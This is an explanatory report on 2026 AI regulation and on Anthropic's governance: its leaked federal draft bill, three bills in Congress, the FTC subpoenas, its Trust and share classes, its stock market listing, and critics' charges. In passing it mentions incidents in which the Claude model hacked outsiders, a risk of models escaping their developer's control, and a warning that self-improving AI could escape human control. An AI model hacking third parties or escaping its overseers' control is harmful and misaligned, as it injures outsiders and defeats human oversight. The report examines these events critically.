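Anthropic supported SB 53. A California Assembly analysis lists two trade groups against the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and three more that opposed it unless amended. Amodei says that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, but that the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other large AI company neutral. He writes that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in the Illinois law.

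Companies and investors also spent heavily on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action.

The largest federal dispute was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies that favour preemption say they cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents fear that Congress will override the state laws and put little in their place. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws but, Gallagher notes, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. It also asked Congress to require independent tests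 of the most powerful models (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*).

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

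The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order a model's suspension, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the threshold in the company's draft as copied from California law. The numbers match, but the California law, SB 53, uses them to help define which dangers a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may stop a model.

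Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, identified further obstacles to blocking a model. The court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits. Hashim did think the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates research were good.

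The draft would have overridden the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. It would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or for what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June position and its warnings about how fast AI is advancing.

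Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legal language at the request of congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He agreed that the wording on preemption needed to change. He also defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied. He had three main objections:

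- Anthropic had said it would accept preemption only in return for a very strong federal standard, and this draft did not contain one.
- Some AI disasters are irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. It had already done this with Fable 5, but without a proper procedure.
- The threshold had always been a compromise with industry, and the attack on Hugging Face had since strengthened the case for a lower one.

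The journalist Brian Merchant called the bill "a bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026). He described it as a form of regulatory capture that would require little of Anthropic and reduce the political demand for better rules. He pointed out that none of the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, would have been serious enough for the government to intervene.

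Merchant overstates his case when he writes that the bill would legally permit AI to kill dozens of people without penalty. Limiting the government's power to block a model does not excuse a company from liability for the harm the model causes, and Cimino said the draft preserved state liability law. But liability applies only after the harm occurs, and Merchant is right that the draft would have left the government few ways to stop a model after a serious warning that fell short of a catastrophe.

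In his December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He had not read the draft because, he said, it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026), Amodei was answering Bullock, who had argued that Anthropic should now be judged by its actions. The admission makes it less likely that Amodei deliberately planned to weaken state laws. But congressional offices had received the text from Anthropic and had good reason to think it represented the company's views.

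Amodei also argued that a bill can look lenient and still be strict in practice. He wrote that agencies with unlimited power over releases may never develop a disciplined process and so approve too much, while those that must justify their decisions to a court tend to be more rigorous. The FAA's leniency toward Boeing fits this theory. American drug regulation doesn't fit as well, because a manufacturer must prove that its drug is safe and effective before selling it. Mowshowitz's approach would keep the court review Amodei wants, but the model would stay offline while the judge decided.

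### Three bills in Congress

By early December lawmakers had proposed much stronger bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All of the bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
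| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The government can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

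The SAFE AI Act deals best with a company that weakens its own policy, because the government would write the standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

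The politics of preemption also changed quickly. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought the preemption made it worse than no bill. Six months later, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

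Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Maloy is the only Republican among the sponsors of these three bills.

### The Federal Trade Commission's existing powers

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of existing consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

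The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about a product's safety. This could give a voluntary commitment legal force, since a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving its customers. But a company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, is harder to accuse of deception.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. It first obtains an order to stop, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order about users' privacy. The fine was large enough to matter, but it came seven years after the order.

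The FTC investigation could also be political. Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and his administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. But the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, which had a Pentagon contract and much better relations with the White House, and the summer's incidents gave the agency an ordinary reason to investigate both companies.

### Whether state oversight is worth its dangers

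Critics of state oversight are right that companies shape the rules. Amodei himself describes two bills whose authors needed a large AI company to stay neutral. But in these cases, regulatory capture has mainly meant weaker rules for the leading companies rather than the cartel that Andreessen predicted. Most large companies fought SB 1047, and the law that followed, SB 53, required less of them. Most of SB 53 does not apply to small developers.

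People also move between companies and the groups that advise governments on regulating them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's expert report and contributed to *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify*, now works at OpenAI. Another contributor went to the California agency that receives incident reports. A complete ban on such moves would do harm because regulators need people who understand the technology. Waiting periods like those for auditors would reduce the temptation to please a future employer.

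Critics have good evidence that laws are slow. The RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after Hochul signed it. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write the technical standards, but she doesn't want companies to write them either. She points to accounting, where a federal agency oversees an independent body of experts that sets the rules. Such a body could update its standards faster than a legislature could.

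Political retaliation is a more serious objection, since the government has already punished Anthropic in ways that one court found unlawful. A licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act would give every administration power over each company's next product. But the government did not need an AI safety law to punish Anthropic, so blocking such a law would not protect companies from a hostile president. A law could offer some protection if it applied the same standards to every developer, required officials to give written reasons and guaranteed a quick court hearing.

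The best argument for state oversight is that governments have powers that nobody else has. An attorney general can demand documents that METR can only request, and two attorneys general helped stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control. SB 53 also binds xAI and Meta, whether or not they want to follow Anthropic's example. There is much less evidence that the new laws have made any model safer. They are recent and mostly require disclosure, and nobody has yet seriously tried to enforce one against a frontier developer.

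## Anthropic's trust, stock market listing and disputed record

Because governments enforce so little, much still depends on who controls each developer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so Delaware's attorney general could act for the public when it restructured. Anthropic has always been a business, and no official has that role. Its founders relied instead on a type of company that need not put profit first and a trust that chooses most of the directors.

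### What the directors owe shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form that OpenAI's business took in 2025. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The filing states that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

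Delaware law does not specify how much weight each interest deserves. Courts will generally uphold the directors' choice if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a sensible person could accept. Anthropic's board could therefore delay a profitable model for safety reasons without breaching its duty to investors. It could also release a risky model and defend that decision as a reasonable balance.

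Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how the directors strike this balance. In a private company, they need at least 2% of the shares, which in Anthropic's case would have cost about $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Going public therefore meant that many more investors could afford to bring such a lawsuit, including any who bought shares because they care about safety. The directors' wide discretion would still make the lawsuit hard to win.

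### Who elects the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, elects and can remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

Before the listing, Anthropic divided its shares into five classes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains most of the terms in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

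| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | Up to 49.9% of general shareholder votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes, including those for the three directors the Trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specific matters | No |
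| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The Class F share is new, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the founders keep their majority no matter how many of their own shares they give away, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

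This arrangement addresses one of the problems at OpenAI, where investors pressed for Altman's return. Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot vote out its founders, whether for being too cautious or for being reckless, so the Trust is the main formal check on the founders.

### How strong the Trust is

A majority of Anthropic's board can dismiss the chief executive, and the Trust can choose a majority of the directors, but it had left one of its seats empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used the company's charter to work out who held each seat in early October. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but had not replaced Jay Kreps, who left in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Because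 the chief executive normally breaks a tie, the Trust's three directors could all have voted against management and still lost.

Changing the Trust is difficult but possible. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given a similar coalition formal votes. Anthropic's staff might use their votes differently, since some of them have pressed the company to be more careful. But they also own shares that would lose value if the Trust stopped an important product.

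The trustees' backgrounds matter because much depends on their judgement. In late October the four were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have run or advised large institutions, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The founders helped choose the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

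*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier had not seen any rule that would send the decision to release a dangerous model to the board. The Trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could also block major decisions. Four days before the filing, Anthropic had still not disclosed the terms.

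The Trust is not publicly known to have ever overruled Anthropic's management. The trustees may have agreed with every important decision, settled their disagreements in private, or been unwilling to object. For instance, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, outsiders learned what the company thought but not whether any trustee had argued against it. OpenAI's board also looked powerful but proved weaker when it used its power, and nobody knows how Anthropic's Trust would do in a similar crisis.

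### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had set the price at $83 the evening before (Anthropic, 2026), which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The sale closed the next day, and Anthropic (2026) announced that buyers had taken 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at $83 each. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described Anthropic as about to become the most valuable public benefit corporation.

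The new shareholders have almost no control over Anthropic. The company warned in the filing that they would generally be unable to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". They can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt employees paid partly in shares and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. The threat of selling is weaker than a vote, but OpenAI's investors had no votes on its nonprofit board either.

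The listing also requires Anthropic to report regularly on its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important, which could include its safety practices. This makes a false claim about safeguards riskier for Anthropic than when it appeared only in a voluntary policy. But securities law is meant to protect investors from losing money through deception, so Anthropic would meet its duty to them if it openly said it was taking a risk with everyone else's safety.

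Anthropic's spending plans may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total computing commitments at about $800 billion. He also calculated that it had about $131 billion in hand before the sale and had brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so it was in no immediate danger. But Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay its future bills, regardless of who elects its board.

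### What Anthropic told investors about risk

In the filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", an unusual warning for a company to give potential investors. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the company had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He noted that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

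The political warnings were more specific. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its public positions could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic said it might face investigations or selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It expected to continue its political advocacy anyway. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so they are a poor guide to what its leaders think is likely. Still, after the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic is clearly aware of what a hostile government could do to it.

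Mowshowitz found the business plan more awkward. He summarised it as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had given the same process as one of his main reasons for slowing down. The two statements are consistent only if the whole industry slows down at once, and Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not do it alone. Amodei proved him partly wrong on 30 November by announcing the training delay, although the company's AI-driven research continued.

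### Critics within the safety movement

Some AI safety advocates had distrusted Anthropic long before the listing. In a 2025 post on LessWrong, Remmelt Ellen argued that the company's leading researchers had acted as moderate accelerationists, people who favour some caution but whose work speeds AI up. Several of them had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic, and those models encouraged other companies to join the AI race. It is hard to know how much later the race would have started without their work. The argument does not assume that the researchers had bad motives, because people who sincerely worry about AI can still speed up its development.

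Later that year Mikhail Samin, who runs a small AI governance institute, argued on the same forum that Anthropic could not be trusted unless its governance changed. He wrote that Amodei had privately assured people the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but that it then did. He also objected to its lobbying and to changes in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and doubted that the board and the Trust were independent enough to hold Anthropic's leaders to their mission.

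Outsiders can't check private assurances, but events have since supported two of Samin's other complaints. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause a few months later. It has also changed its governance since then, but the most important change, the Class F share, gave the founders more power. Amodei now says openly that Anthropic's strategy works far better if the company is at the frontier.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

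On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a joint statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

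About 90 people had their names on the site. Some are advocates who want AI development stopped, such as Nate Soares, the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, and Samin. Others are eminent academics from outside the field, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement under the name Beff Jezos that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

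The signatories' range of views makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. It also limits what they can jointly ask for, since Verdon and PauseAI can both reject Anthropic's claim to be the responsible developer but would want opposite things from a government. A few signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, depends on open models that stricter rules might restrict.

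The charge about racing is well supported, since Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as central to its business. The charge about pledges is right in substance, but "quietly" does not fairly describe the largest change, which Anthropic announced and defended at length in February. It better describes earlier changes, such as the escape clause that the company loosened in a footnote in 2024. Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. The company circulated a weak federal bill and had asked for SB 1047 to be softened, but it also supported SB 53 and the stronger law in Illinois.

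Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends on what it is compared with. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest grade of any developer's, but that grade was only a B-. It is therefore compatible with the decision of the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, to sign the statement in November.

Anthropic does not seem to have published a reply to the statement. Amodei had answered much the same criticism a month earlier.

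### Two lists from October

After the leak of Anthropic's draft bill in October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin asked what kind of company it really was. He gave nine examples from the past year, which Mowshowitz sets out in full. The first four served the company's growth directly, and the rest concerned its promises and its dealings with Washington:

- a team to design its own chips
- computing deals worth $500 billion
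- the use of Claude to "lead" 26% of its AI development tasks
- heavy spending of computing power on faster AI research
- the removal of its commitment to slow or stop alone
- a separate and weaker compliance framework, with nothing binding on internal use of its models
- a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration"
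- the comment "you can't do safety from second place", after the White House accord
- the draft bill.

Amodei replied on X with things Anthropic had done in the same period that cost it money or political favour:

- support for SB 53 and other state laws
- strict filters against biological misuse
- a delay to the release of its Mythos model
- a policy essay calling for regulation
- the refusal of the Pentagon's terms
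- support for limits on exports of advanced chips
- a ban on sales to companies based in China
- detailed public reports on its models
- the gift of about 5% of the company's shares to a fund for public benefit.

He thought his list far outweighed Calvin's. By Mowshowitz's account, he called the first four of Calvin's items ordinary business that came before his proposal for a slowdown, and defended the two policy changes as necessary flexibility. He agreed Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better, and took responsibility for them, but he did not think a company should expect to avoid every mistake.

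His main defence was that much of what Calvin disliked followed from the race to the top, which he thinks works much better when the company is in the lead. He also welcomed the criticism, writing that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size were not criticised "basically every day".

### Which acts say something about motive

Nobody can add up two such lists, because a chip team and a lawsuit have no common unit. A better method is to ask whether each act would be too expensive for a company that cared only about profit. That is the test of a costly signal, and it can be put in numbers. Let the odds be the probability that a company is sincere divided by the probability that it is purely commercial. When the company does something, an observer should update them like this:

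new odds = old odds × (chance that a sincere company would do it ÷ chance that a commercial one would)

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or commercially motivated. If a sincere company would take some action 80% of the time and a commercial one 60% of the time, seeing the action raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 57%. If the chances are 60% and 10%, it rises to 86%. These figures are invented, but they show that even an expensive action can be weak evidence of sincerity if a commercial company would be nearly as likely to take it.

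The table applies three questions to four items from Amodei's list and three from Calvin's.

| Act | What did it cost? | Could a purely commercial firm have done it? | Can Anthropic reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | An agreement worth up to $200 million, and the risk of losing far more | Unlikely, and OpenAI accepted looser terms | It could drop its limits, but not undo the damage |
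| Filtering requests about biological weapons | Computing power, and customers annoyed by wrongly blocked requests | Yes, in a weaker form, to avoid blame for an attack | Easily |
| Delaying Mythos | About two months of wider sales | Yes, to avoid blame for hacking | It was temporary from the start |
| Giving 5% of its shares to a fund | About $70 billion at the listing price | Yes, for its reputation, but rarely on this scale | That depends on the fund's rules |
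| Signing computing deals | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | Only at great expense |
| Removing the pledge to pause | The trust of some supporters | Yes | Easily |
| Blaming misconfiguration in the letter to Congress | Credibility | Yes | It later backed away from the letter |

The refusal of the Pentagon's terms does best. The danger was large and immediate, and a rival in the same position signed.

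Two of Amodei's other examples are weaker. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations in April because it was so good at hacking, but in June began selling a model of the same class to the general public. The biological filters are a better sign if they are much stricter than a lawyer would recommend, but Anthropic could loosen them at any time.

The share gift is enormous, but the founders bore only about a tenth of the cost. Each of the seven held about 240 million Class A shares, and together they owned roughly a tenth of the company. If they keep their personal pledges to give away 80% of their wealth, that will be a stronger signal about them. Both kinds of gift are evidence of generosity more than of caution. Bilanz reported that the fund could give to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways.

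Every act on Amodei's list is also hard to interpret because Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it sell models and recruit staff. A purely commercial company with the same brand would make some visible sacrifices too, as advertising. Sacrifices that customers and recruits would never hear about are therefore the most informative, and embedded evaluators such as METR are much better placed than the public to find them.

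Calvin's list has the opposite weakness. A sincere believer in the race to the top would buy as much computing power as a cynic, so the deals are almost no evidence of Anthropic's motives. Removing the pledge is hardly better evidence, because a company that believed pausing alone would make the world less safe would also have removed it. The letter to Congress is more damaging. Anthropic was founded to warn people about AI, so it had good reason to tell lawmakers that its model's behaviour might be a bad sign. Instead, it gave them the explanation that any software company would have preferred.

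The computing deals matter more for what Anthropic will do next. They are harder to reverse than anything else on either list, and they make a long pause more expensive every year, no matter how sincere the people who signed them are.
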